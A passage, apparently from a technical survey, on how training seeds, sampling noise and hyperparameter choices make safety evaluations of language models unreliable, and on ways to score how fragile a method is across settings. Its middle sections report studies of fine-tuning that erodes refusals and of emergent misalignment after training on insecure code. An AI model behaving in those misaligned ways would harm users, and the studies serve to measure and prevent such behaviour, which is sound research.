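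The table gives the averages. Its last column shows how often, when one model failed a prompt at least nine times in ten, the other model did too.

| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates | Reliable failures in common |
|---|---|---|
| Base model (different post-training seeds) | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Data recipe only (different pretraining seeds) | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

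Changing the post-training seed made almost no difference to which prompts a model failed on. Changing the pretraining seed lowered the correlation between models' failures by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The order was the same for all 25 recipes. A model's failures on 50 randomly chosen prompts identified which of the 75 pretraining runs it came from 98% of the time.

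The data recipe mattered much more for how often a model failed overall, accounting for 49% of the variance in average failure rate, compared with 32% for the base model and 19% for the post-training seed. The two results are compatible because a correlation doesn't depend on the overall level. If one model fails exactly twice as often as another on every prompt, their failure rates still have a correlation of 1.

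Measurement noise explains very little of the 19%. Each average covers about 64,000 answers, so random sampling can move it by only about 0.2 percentage points.

A developer who reruns only the alignment stage will miss much of the variation. The base model accounts for 32% of the variance and the post-training seed for 19%, so the reruns would miss 63% of the variance among models trained on the same data. The measured standard deviation would be about 61% of its full size. These shares are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 16% to 59% for the base model and 11% to 37% for the post-training seed.

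Estimating a recipe's average failure rate from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between recipes. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, 23.4% of the comparisons ranked the recipes in the opposite order from the six-model averages. Using three base models reduced the standard error to 1.99 points. If the 32-to-19 split also holds for this error, using three post-training seeds on a single base model would have reduced it only to about 3.0.

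The classifier missed many refusals, and put the average failure rate at 52.8% when an audit suggested 27.8%. If it made the same mistakes on similar answers from models with a shared base, it would exaggerate how alike those models are. To check, two of the researchers labeled 1,200 answers from four models by hand. Before any correction for noise, the gap in correlation between models that shared a base and models that shared only a recipe was 0.156 with their labels and 0.203 with the classifier's. The interval for the hand-labeled gap is wide, from 0.036 to 0.294. The classifier may have exaggerated the effect, but it didn't create it.

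The models are also tiny by current standards. The gap appeared at 150 million and 300 million parameters as well, but this is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. The pattern is not universal either. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT, an older kind of language model, in which a new fine-tuning seed changed the model's predictions more than a new pretraining seed did.

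All 150 models went through the same alignment procedure, so the study can't show whether DPO varies more between seeds than some other method. It also didn't include any reinforcement learning. With PPO, post-training could well account for more than 19% of the variation between seeds, because PPO also samples answers during training.

### The same seed does not give the same model

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of the base models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. After post-training, the three models did not all fail on the same prompts, so the seed alone did not determine the outcome. Their correlation was 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models with different pretraining seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a base, all for the same data recipe. Repeating the seed therefore closed only about a sixth of the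 gap between using different seeds and sharing a base.

The small rounding differences described above are the most likely cause of the mismatch between runs. The original run's different hardware and software don't seem to explain it, because the two new runs used the same machines as each other and still matched only slightly better (0.851) than they matched the original (0.839 and 0.842). Two further runs each copied either the starting weights or the data order of the original, but not both, and neither showed any detectable extra similarity.

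"Seed variance" is therefore a slightly misleading name, at least for pretraining, because most of the variation between seeds would also appear between repeated runs of the same seed. This weakens the case for pairing runs by seed to cancel the randomness they share. Pairing may still work for post-training, which is much shorter and gives rounding differences less time to grow, but the study did not test this.

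### Repeating only the later training

Most of the other evidence comes from repeated fine-tuning of a single base model. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two datasets of everyday questions and answers, with five seeds for each combination of model and dataset. This kind of training can weaken a model's refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful, so the experiment tests how well earlier alignment survives. They measured harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that the model fulfilled.

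Harmfulness rose substantially in every combination, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the same recipe gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

Random variation in training probably doesn't explain all of that gap, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 prompts, sampling alone could typically spread five scores over a range of up to 4.5 points. The gap is also the largest of many that Fraser and colleagues measured, so chance probably inflated it. They conclude only that anyone claiming one model is safer than another should estimate the uncertainty.

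The amount of variation also depends on the metric. López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, trained Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering ordinary questions about politics. They repeated three versions of the training with a second seed and compared the results after each pass through the data. The refusal rate on harmful political requests differed by at most 4.1 points between seeds. Over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts the model wrongly refuses, differed by up to 8.0 points on a standard test.

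The comparison is not clear-cut, because the refusal test had 6,000 prompts and the over-refusal test only 250. At an over-refusal rate of 15%, the difference between two models on 250 prompts has a standard error of up to 3.2 points. The largest of 35 such differences could easily reach 8 points even if the training seed had no effect. López-Ávila and colleagues also used two matched sets of 1,539 prompts, one harmful and one harmless, which make a fairer comparison. On these sets, the largest differences were 3.1 points for refusal and 6.5 for over-refusal. This still suggests that the training was more consistent in teaching the model what to refuse than what to answer.

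Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found a starker contrast in a much larger model. They used an adapter to fine-tune a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, and ran the same recipe with three seeds, which set the adapter's starting weights and the order of the data. Accuracy on a set of Greek questions varied between seeds (76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%), but all three fine-tuned models reasoned in Greek every time. The original model did not reason in Greek on any of 1,000 questions.

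The 7.7-point range was larger than any measured effect of data or training recipe, and it overturned five conclusions already written down. One of the three runs had gone wrong. It also failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% for the others, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect bad formatting more than bad reasoning. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

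The stability of the output language is limited evidence of consistency between seeds, because its score was at the maximum and could not vary upwards. Kirouane and Petrocheilos point this out and offer the length of the reasoning as better evidence, since it had no such ceiling and its median stayed between 132 and 152 words. The pattern still matters for a fragility score, because the target behaviour appeared in every run while something that nobody intended to change got much worse in one of them. A developer who measured only the spread of the target behaviour would have judged this recipe perfectly robust.

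Changing the seed can also change whether a study finds an effect at all. In *emergent misalignment*, a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for it in 12 open models, fine-tuning each on insecure code with two seeds and comparing it with a copy trained on secure code. Two models showed a statistically significant effect with both seeds. Three more showed a significant effect with only one seed, so a researcher who had run a single seed on those models could have reported either result.

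The verdicts disagreed more than the underlying results did. For Llama-3.1-70B, the insecure version scored 0.99 points worse on a ten-point alignment scale with one seed, which was not significant, and 2.06 points worse with the other, which was. The effect was in the same direction both times, and the fact that only one was significant doesn't show that the two differ significantly from each other. Much of the disagreement comes from sorting a continuous quantity into two categories.

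The seed also affected when to stop training, which matters more in practice. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models often learned the coding task before they became misaligned, and they recommend stopping early. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who reused the stopping point from one run in the next could have trained for twice as long as was safe. Evaluations of safeguards can also be unreliable. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns, based on several case studies, that evaluations can easily make published defences look more durable than they are.

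### Noise in the test

Some of the variation in these studies comes from sampling rather than training. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, kept the models fixed and varied only the sampling. Four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered 876 harmful requests at four temperatures, with five sampling seeds at each temperature. Another language model labeled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

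Many of these changes were between refusing and complying partially. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with a changed label fell from 24.9% to 11.4%. Changes were concentrated in requests where the right answer is debatable. For one of the models, 89% of requests for copyrighted text got unstable labels (fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed), compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

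At temperature 0 a sampling seed should have no effect, yet 5% to 12% of the labels still changed. Some of this came from the hardware. Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text all five times for 73.4% of the requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. The judge was also inconsistent. Qwen's five answers were identical for 154 requests, and the judge gave those identical answers different labels for 9 of them. Fraser and colleagues attribute all the variation they saw at temperature 0 to the training seed, which is probably a little too simple.

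An average over many prompts is far more stable than any single label because changes in opposite directions largely cancel out. A rough calculation from Larsen's figures suggests that sampling at temperature 1 gives the average refusal rate over all 876 requests a standard deviation of no more than about 1 percentage point. A developer can therefore estimate how often a model fails from one answer per prompt, if there are enough prompts. Finding out which prompts it fails on takes many answers to each, which is why Chang and colleagues collected 20 per prompt.

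Small tests don't get this benefit. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on mathematics problems with 20 sampling seeds each. One popular test, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. The paper reports a standard deviation between seeds of 5 to 15 points. The upper figure looks too high, since independent answers to 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and no value in the main results table exceeds 9. But even 5 points is more than the improvement many papers report. When the team retested several models trained with reinforcement learning from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, most showed no significant improvement over it.

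They recommend at least ten sampling seeds for tests this small. But when they ran the same model on five computer clusters, its average score on AIME 2024 still varied by up to 8 points. This error doesn't shrink as $m$ grows, so a developer who trains and tests each seed on a different cluster could mistake differences between machines for seed variance.

A researcher can separate the effect of the training seed from that of the sampling seed by testing every trained model with the same set of sampling seeds. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) did this for a text-to-image model in *No Safe Dose*. They trained it with five seeds on data in which 1.2% of the images were unsafe, and with the same five seeds on the same data without those images. Each of the ten models then generated 10,000 images with each of five sampling seeds.

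With the unfiltered data, the share of unsafe outputs had a standard deviation of 0.65 percentage points across the 25 tests, and the training seed accounted for 6% of the variance. With the filtered data, the standard deviation was 2.68 points and the training seed accounted for 55% of the variance. At face value, removing the unsafe images made the model safer on average (17.7% unsafe outputs instead of 21.8%) but much less predictable.

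The extra unpredictability in the results for the filtered data may not exist, because the figures are hard to believe. If the 10,000 images are independent, sampling noise should move the result by about 0.4 points, but one of the filtered models scored from 11.4% to 19.6% depending on the generation seed. In both sets of results, the five scores for one training seed are also identical, in order, to the five scores for one generation seed, which looks like a copying error. When Friedrich and colleagues retrained the filtered model with two of the same seeds for a separate check, the unsafe rates at the end of training were 15.62% and 15.60%.

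## Ways to turn a sweep into a single score

A sweep produces a table with a score for every setting on every task. To compare how fragile two methods are, a researcher has to reduce each table to a single number, and different ways of doing this can rank the methods in opposite orders. Suppose we train two invented methods at three settings each and test them for helpfulness and harmlessness on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging every score over so many seeds that luck no longer matters.

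| | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, helpfulness | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Method A, harmlessness | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Method A, mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Method B, helpfulness | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Method B, harmlessness | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Method B, mean | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

With method A, the setting decides which goal the model meets. With method B, it decides how well the model meets both.

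### Average shortfall from the best setting

The average shortfall is the gap between the best setting's score and the average over all $H$ settings:

$$S = \max_h s(h) - \frac{1}{H}\sum_h s(h)$$

The shortfall is the best setting's score minus the average score across all settings. It measures how much a developer should expect to lose by picking a setting at random instead of using the best one. On the mean of the two tests, method B's best setting scores 0.8 and its average is 0.47, so its shortfall is 0.33. Method A's shortfall is 0 because all its settings have the same mean.

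Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, used this kind of score for the learning rate in pretraining. They trained small language models at seven learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.3 and compared the final losses, where lower is better:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\min(\ell(\eta),\, \ell_0) - \ell^*\big]$$

Here $\ell(\eta)$ is the loss at learning rate $\eta$, $\ell^*$ is the lowest loss in the sweep, and $\ell_0$ is the loss of the untrained model. The cap at $\ell_0$ stops one exploding run from dominating the average. This makes sense in pretraining, where the untrained model produces gibberish, but it would be a mistake in alignment, where the starting model is already useful. Mahadik and colleagues found DPO settings that made the starting model worse, and with a cap at that model's score, those settings would count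 as harmless.

Wortsman and colleagues point out that a model performing at chance at every learning rate has a sensitivity of zero, and they advise against reading the score without the full curve. Method A has a subtler version of this problem. Its shortfall is zero even though one setting gives a helpful model that often does harm and another gives a harmless model of little use.

### The gain from tuning each task separately

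Adkins and colleagues define sensitivity as the mean score when the researcher tunes the method separately for each task, minus the mean score of the best single setting. With $\Gamma(e,h)$ for the score of setting $h$ on task $e$, and $E$ tasks,

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e} \max_h \Gamma(e,h) \;-\; \max_h \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h)$$

Method A reaches 0.9 on each test when tuned for that test, but only 0.6 with any single setting, so its sensitivity is 0.3. Method B does best on both tests with its first setting, so its sensitivity is 0. Method A is therefore more fragile by this score, although Method B is more fragile by the average shortfall.

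Adkins sensitivity and the shortfall on the task mean always add up to the total obtained by calculating the average shortfall on each test separately and then taking the mean across tests. This total is 0.30 for method A and 0.33 for method B. It measures the gap between a random setting and separate tuning for each test. Adkins sensitivity measures only the part of that gap between the best single setting and separate tuning, so it ignores how hard the best single setting is to find. A method that works at only one setting in a million can have a sensitivity of zero, provided that setting works on every test.

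The meaning of the score also depends on what counts as a task. A researcher who trains agents on video games can give each game its own agent and setting, but a developer who releases one language model must use the same setting for helpfulness and harmlessness, so that developer could not get method A's separately tuned score of 0.9. If each test counts as a task, the score measures how much the goals conflict. To measure the need for retuning, each task should be a separate training project with its own base model or preference data. Mahadik and colleagues' largest models would be sensitive by this second measure, because their best setting on one dataset was the worst on another.

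Because the sensitivity score is a difference, a weak method can look good, since one with a peak score of 0.2 cannot lose more than 0.2. Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) therefore divide sensitivity by the peak score in *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*. They trained about 27,000 agents to compare versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for controlling robots, with each other and with PPO. On tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the force at a joint, PPO lost 37.9% of its peak score when one setting had to serve every task. Standard SAC lost 17.5%, and the best new version lost 13.8%.

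They also measured transfer by choosing the setting with the best average on all tasks but one and testing it on the remaining task. The best version of SAC kept about 75% of its peak, and PPO kept less than half. In the invented example, a developer who tunes method A on helpfulness alone gets 0.3 on harmlessness, a loss of 0.6, which is twice the method's Adkins sensitivity. Transfer is closer to what an alignment developer needs to know, because the next base model usually doesn't exist when the developer chooses defaults.

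### Putting tasks on one scale

Averaging over tasks requires a common scale. In the experiment by Adkins and colleagues, well-tuned PPO earned about 2,312 points on HalfCheetah and 33 on Swimmer, another simulated robot. In a raw average, a 2% change on HalfCheetah would outweigh everything that PPO achieved on Swimmer. They instead pooled the results for each task, found the 5th and 95th percentiles, $p_5$ and $p_{95}$, and rescaled each average score $\hat p$:

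$$\Gamma = \frac{\hat p - p_5}{p_{95} - p_5}$$

They preferred percentiles to the minimum and maximum because a single extreme result moves them less.

*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) replaces each score with the share of pooled runs that did worse. This handles oddly shaped data well, but it keeps only the order of the runs, not the distances between them. A run that does slightly worse than most and a run that wrecks the model can get similar scores if few other runs fall between them. This is a serious drawback for a fragility score, whose main purpose is to detect wrecked models.

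Both scales also depend on the other methods in the pool. A run that beats 25 of 100 others gets 0.25 under the ranking scheme. If 100 runs of a method that always fails are added, the same run gets 0.63. Fixed reference points avoid this. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) sets 0 at the score of random play and 1 at the average score in the recorded data from which its agents learned. For alignment, the starting model's score would be a natural zero, so any setting that damages the model would get a negative score.

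### Normalising PPO's advantages

Adkins and colleagues tested their score on PPO and six modified versions of it. Three of the modifications normalise the *advantage*, an estimate of how much better an action was than the average action in the same situation. PPO uses advantages to determine which actions to make more likely, and their size varies with the size of each task's rewards. Rescaling them to a standard size should let one learning rate suit more tasks. Some of these modifications came from DreamerV3, a system known for working on many tasks with the same hyperparameters.

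The experiment varied four hyperparameters: the learning rates of PPO's two networks, the weight on a bonus for trying varied actions, and lambda, which controls how far ahead the algorithm looks when it estimates rewards. Testing five values of each gave 625 settings. With five simulated robots, 200 runs per setting and seven versions of PPO, this came to over 4.3 million runs and about 4.5 years of computing on one graphics processor.

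All three kinds of advantage normalisation raised both PPO's tuned performance and its sensitivity. None of the six modifications raised performance while lowering sensitivity. Compressing the targets of PPO's value estimates lowered performance and may have raised sensitivity slightly. Normalising the agent's observations may have lowered sensitivity a little, but the intervals were too wide to be sure.

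A method can become more sensitive and still work better for a developer who never retunes it. Sensitivity is the tuned score minus the score of the best single setting, so if a change raises the tuned score by more than it raises sensitivity, the best single setting has improved too. The most common form of advantage normalisation, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, had this effect on PPO. The other two forms, which divide by a range of percentiles, raised sensitivity by more than the tuned score, so their best single setting got worse, which would hurt a developer who doesn't retune.

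Some settings made training diverge, meaning the numbers in the network grew out of control. Adkins and colleagues dropped any setting where this happened in more than 10% of runs, and for the remaining settings they averaged only the runs that did not diverge. A setting that fails one time in twelve could therefore come out as the best. That is acceptable for a study of typical performance, but a fragility score for an alignment method should count the failed runs.

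They also acknowledge that sensitivity depends on the set of tasks, on how finely the researcher divides each hyperparameter's range, and on the normalisation. Somebody could make a method look robust by adding easy tasks. If the invented example had a third test on which every setting of method A scored 0.9, A's sensitivity would fall from 0.3 to 0.2. Normalisation partly counteracts this effect. When they removed each of the five robots in turn, the modified versions mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO, but the robots are fairly similar, so this is a mild test.

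Other evidence suggests that the choice of tasks matters a lot. Omi and colleagues drew random groups of 10 to 20 datasets from the 57 continuous-action datasets in their study. The winning algorithm differed from the winner on the full set 25% of the time with 10 datasets, and 15% of the time with 20. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends avoiding averages over tasks because sensitivity and rankings vary so widely between tasks. That advice is hard to reconcile with any single score, but researchers can easily publish the table of results alongside the score.

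### Which hyperparameters need tuning

Sensitivity doesn't show how many hyperparameters need tuning, so Adkins and colleagues also define the *effective hyperparameter dimensionality*, the fewest hyperparameters that a researcher must tune for each task to keep 95% of the peak. The calculation starts from the best single setting, $h^*$. It then allows some of the $n$ hyperparameters to take a different value $h^e_i$ on each task, and holds as many of the others as possible at their value in $h^*$:

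$$d = n - \max_{\{h^e\}} \#\{\,i : h^e_i = h^*_i \text{ for every task } e\,\}$$

subject to

$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_e \Gamma(e,h^e) \;\ge\; 0.95\cdot\frac{1}{E}\sum_e \max_h \Gamma(e,h)$$

If beta is the only hyperparameter in the invented example, method A has a dimensionality of 1, because its best single setting scores 0.6, which is below 95% of its peak (0.855). Method B has a dimensionality of 0. This is the sweep score closest to the everyday meaning of complexity, because it counts the hyperparameters that need tuning. The cut-off is arbitrary, though, and a method that keeps 94% of its peak with no tuning gets a worse score than one that keeps 95%.

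The count also covers only the hyperparameters in the sweep, which in this experiment were four of PPO's 24. Testing five values of each of the 24 in every combination would require about 60 quadrillion settings. Of the four, lambda was the most valuable to tune for plain PPO, and the critic's learning rate was the most valuable for the two percentile versions. Some versions gained almost nothing from tuning a fourth hyperparameter, but others improved steadily with each one tuned.

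Omi and colleagues studied many more algorithms and tasks. They trained 162,864 agents that learn only from recorded data, using ten algorithms and 114 datasets, with about 200 hyperparameter settings for most combinations. For each combination of algorithm and dataset, they measured the rank correlation between each hyperparameter and the score, which shows how consistently the score rises or falls as the hyperparameter increases. They then calculated each hyperparameter's share of the total.

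For most algorithms, one to three hyperparameters had most of the influence. ReBRAC has nine, and the top three typically accounted for 86% of the total, compared with 33% if all nine had mattered equally. But which ones mattered often changed between tasks. For ACT, an algorithm that predicts short sequences of actions, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the length of the sequence mattered more on several robot tasks. On Atari games, however, the learning rate mattered most for every algorithm. ReBRAC's most influential hyperparameter was the weight on a penalty that keeps the agent close to the recorded behaviour. This weight plays much the same role as the KL coefficient.

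Rank correlation can miss an important hyperparameter. If five increasing values of beta score 0.1, 0.6, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the correlation is zero, even though beta determines whether the method succeeds. A KL coefficient could easily behave like this, since a very small penalty lets the model exploit the reward model and a very large one stops it from learning. Omi and colleagues' figures are therefore better evidence that a hyperparameter matters than that it doesn't.

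Good hyperparameter values transferred to new tasks better than the list of important hyperparameters did. For each of six algorithms, Omi and colleagues took the best 10% of settings from past tasks and used the median value of each hyperparameter as its new default. On 25 held-out tasks, the interquartile mean rose from 0.47 with the software's standard defaults to 0.70 with the new ones, compared with 0.93 after full tuning on each task. The new defaults therefore achieved about half of the gain from full tuning.

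Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, propose a score for whether a hyperparameter will need retuning. They rank its values from best to worst in each situation and take the difference between each value's highest and lowest rank. They divide each difference by the largest one possible and average the results over the values. In the invented example, method A scores 0.67 because two of its three settings swap between first and last place while the other stays in the middle. Method B scores 0. Values share a rank if their results overlap, given the spread between seeds, so small differences don't count as changes of order.

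They also describe a case where retuning was mistaken for progress. An algorithm called SiMPLe beat Rainbow on the Atari 100k benchmark, which allows very little play. Other researchers then adjusted Rainbow's hyperparameters for short training, renamed the result DER, and beat SiMPLe with it. Rainbow had looked worse because its settings came from a benchmark with 500 times as much play.

### Acceptable settings, and the best of a few trials

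The share of acceptable settings is the easiest score to explain, but it needs a threshold and a rule for combining test scores. If a setting is acceptable when its mean score is at least 0.55, all of method A's settings pass and one of method B's does. With a threshold of 0.7, none of A's settings pass and one of B's still does. If a setting must instead score at least 0.55 on both tests, each method has one acceptable setting.

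Kleuker and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by plotting the share of acceptable settings at every possible threshold, as in a performance profile. They count each task separately, so a setting that works on half the tasks counts as half acceptable. This is reasonable for robots but not for alignment, where a model that is very helpful but often harmful isn't half acceptable. In their experiment, the choice of score made little difference to which method came first. On the continuous tasks, the same version of SAC had the largest share of good settings at every threshold, the highest peak, the lowest relative sensitivity and the best transfer. Different scores will not always rank real methods as differently as they rank methods A and B.

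If a share $p$ of settings is acceptable, the chance of finding at least one in $k$ random trials is $1-(1-p)^k$. With 10% acceptable, three trials succeed 27% of the time, and it takes 22 trials to reach 90%. A developer usually wants the best setting they can find, though, not just an acceptable one. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, therefore recommend reporting the expected best score after $n$ random trials:

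$$\mathbb{E}[V_n^*] = \sum_v v\,\big(P(V \le v)^n - P(V < v)^n\big)$$

The best of $n$ trials is at most $v$ only if all of them are, which is why the probabilities are raised to the power $n$. Method A's expected best score is 0.60 for any number of trials. Method B's is 0.47 after one trial. After two trials, the chance that at least one hit the best setting is 5/9, the chance that the better one scored 0.5 is 3/9, and the chance that both scored 0.1 is 1/9, so the expected best score is 0.62. Method A is therefore the better choice for a developer with one trial, but method B is better with two.

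Dodge and colleagues found such a crossing when they ran 50 random trials each for two programs that sort sentences by sentiment. The simpler one, logistic regression, had the higher expected accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and a neural network did better with more. Plotting expected performance against the number of trials seems the fairest way to compare a simple alignment method with a complicated one, because it takes the amount of tuning into account. It requires no extra runs if the researcher has already done a random search.

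The formula assumes that a second trial can repeat the first. If the developer never tries the same setting twice, method B's expected best after two trials is 0.70. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) shows that the original estimate is too low on average and that the version without repeats is unbiased. The two differ most when $n$ is close to the number of trials in the search. A follow-up, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), recommends an estimate with a small bias because the unbiased one varies more.

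The far end of the curve is the least certain because it depends on the fewest trials. The median score for the best of ten random trials is the 93rd percentile of single-trial scores, so it depends on the top 7% of settings, and a 50-trial search contains only three or four of those. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) derives confidence bands for such curves without assuming any distribution of scores. The bands are exact for the median curve when scores are continuous, but wider than necessary for the expected curve. The curve also describes random search over one range, as *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025) notes, and an experienced developer who starts from good defaults may do much better.

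### One setting for every task

The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark doesn't measure sensitivity directly. It makes sensitive methods pay for it by allowing each method only one setting for all tasks. Patterson and colleagues give four steps:

1. Run every setting on every task with a few seeds, such as three.
2. Normalise the scores so that the tasks are comparable.
3. Choose the setting with the highest average across tasks.
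4. Run that setting again on every task with many new seeds, such as 100, and report those results.

One paper tested a new benchmark by comparing four algorithms on six small control tasks. It treated the results of 250 runs per setting as the truth and drew smaller samples from those runs to simulate 10,000 studies. Tuning each algorithm separately for each task, with three runs per setting, gave the wrong ranking in 54% of simulated studies on Cliff World and 47% on Acrobot, a task with a swinging double pendulum. With 30 runs per setting, the error rates were still 14% and 22%. The new benchmark, which also used three runs per setting for tuning, gave the correct overall ranking in all 10,000 studies.

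The comparison somewhat favors the benchmark, which was judged on one ranking averaged over six tasks and used 250 runs per task for the final measurement. Its rankings on individual tasks were less consistent. But it took less computing time than tuning for each task with ten runs per setting (1,762 hours against 2,208), because most of its runs used a single setting.

In the same benchmark, an algorithm called DeepQ looked reliable when tuned separately for each task, but with one setting for all six tasks it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander. Choosing the setting on only two of the six tasks made the rankings extremely unstable, even with 100 runs per setting. An alignment developer who tunes on two benchmarks and then reports results on a dozen is doing something similar.

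### Why the best of many settings looks too good

Most of these scores contain a maximum, and the maximum of several noisy numbers is too high on average, because the setting that comes first has usually had good luck as well as good hyperparameters. Suppose that $K$ settings are equally good, and that each score is the average of $n$ runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between seeds. If the noise is bell-shaped, the best measured score exceeds the true one by an average of

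$$c_K\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}$$

where $c_K$ is about 0.85 for 3 settings, 1.49 for 9 and 3.1 for 625. With nine settings, one run each and a standard deviation of 5 points, the winner looks 7.4 points better than it is. Five runs per setting reduce the error to 3.3 points, and 20 runs reduce it to 1.7. Adkins and colleagues' 200 runs per setting kept it to about a fifth of a standard deviation, despite their 625 settings.

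The bias from reporting the best score favours methods with more hyperparameters. If a researcher tries three values of each hyperparameter and one seed per setting, DPO gets three settings for beta, and SimPO gets nine for beta and gamma. With the same 5-point standard deviation, SimPO's best score would be 3.2 points higher on average, even if the two methods were identical and no setting made a difference. Giving every method the same number of runs removes this advantage.

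Noise also inflates sensitivity scores. For nine equally good settings, the average shortfall would come out at 7.4 points when the true value is zero, and a curve of the expected best score would rise with every trial even though no setting is better than the others. Adkins sensitivity subtracts one maximum from another, but the errors cancel only partly, because averaging over tasks makes the second maximum less noisy. With independent noise on five tasks, about 4 of the 7.4 points remain. If all the tasks test the same language model, they share some of the noise and less of the bias remains.

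Noise also leads researchers to choose the wrong setting. Patterson and colleagues measured how much worse the chosen setting was than the true best one. With ten or fewer seeds, this loss was several times larger under separate tuning than under their benchmark. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (2013) shows that no method of estimating the best setting's true score is unbiased in general, and notes that an estimate that errs low is safer for claiming an improvement over a baseline.

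The fourth step of the benchmark provides such an estimate. New seeds give an unbiased measurement of the chosen setting, whose true score can't be higher than the best setting's. A researcher can correct Adkins sensitivity in the same way, by using new seeds to rerun both the task's winner and the best single setting on each task. With five tasks and 20 seeds, this takes up to 200 extra runs. Instead of relying on a single winner, Omi and colleagues averaged the top quarter of settings for each algorithm and dataset, which ranked the algorithms in nearly the same order as new runs with five seeds. New seeds don't correct for luck in which prompts the test uses, so a researcher who chose the setting on one set of prompts should report its score on another.

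## What the KL coefficient and DPO's beta change during training

DPO's beta and RLHF's KL coefficient are obvious settings to sweep because developers use them to control how far training moves a model from the reference model. Developers usually expect a smaller value to let the model move further, and the mathematics supports this for a model trained to convergence. Real runs stop before convergence, however, and beta also affects how quickly they approach it.

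### The usual reading

The expectation comes from the RLHF objective. Substituting the formula for its best solution, $\pi^*$, turns the objective into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \lambda\log Z(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model being trained, so the objective is highest when the model equals $\pi^*$. A smaller $\lambda$ shifts more of $\pi^*$'s probability to high-reward responses, which moves it further from the reference model.

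DPO gives the preferred answer a winning probability of $\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, with beta equal to $\lambda$. If a share $p$ of people prefer that answer, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(\beta\Delta)=p$, or

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 75% of people prefer it, the target margin is 11 at a beta of 0.1 and 110 at a beta of 0.01.

Kruzhilov points out that beta equals $\lambda/s_a$, where $\lambda$ is the KL coefficient and $s_a$ is the scale of the noise in people's choices. Beta therefore equals $\lambda$ only when $s_a = 1$, and the preference data cannot separate $\lambda$ from $s_a$. If a developer switches to annotators who are twice as inconsistent, the same beta corresponds to a KL coefficient twice as large.

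Preference datasets often have only one label per pair. The loss on such a pair, taken alone, keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin minimizes it. Training stops when the updates become negligible or the steps run out, so step size affects the final model.

### Beta also scales the updates

The slope of the DPO loss with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

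The sigmoid factor starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows. The beta in front multiplies every update. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient, so halving beta halves the first step, just as halving the learning rate would.

Kruzhilov works out the consequence by assuming that updates stop mattering once the slope is smaller than some tolerance $\tau$. Setting $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\tau$ gives $1+e^{\beta\Delta}=\beta/\tau$, so the margin reached is

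$$\Delta_{\text{stop}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right)$$

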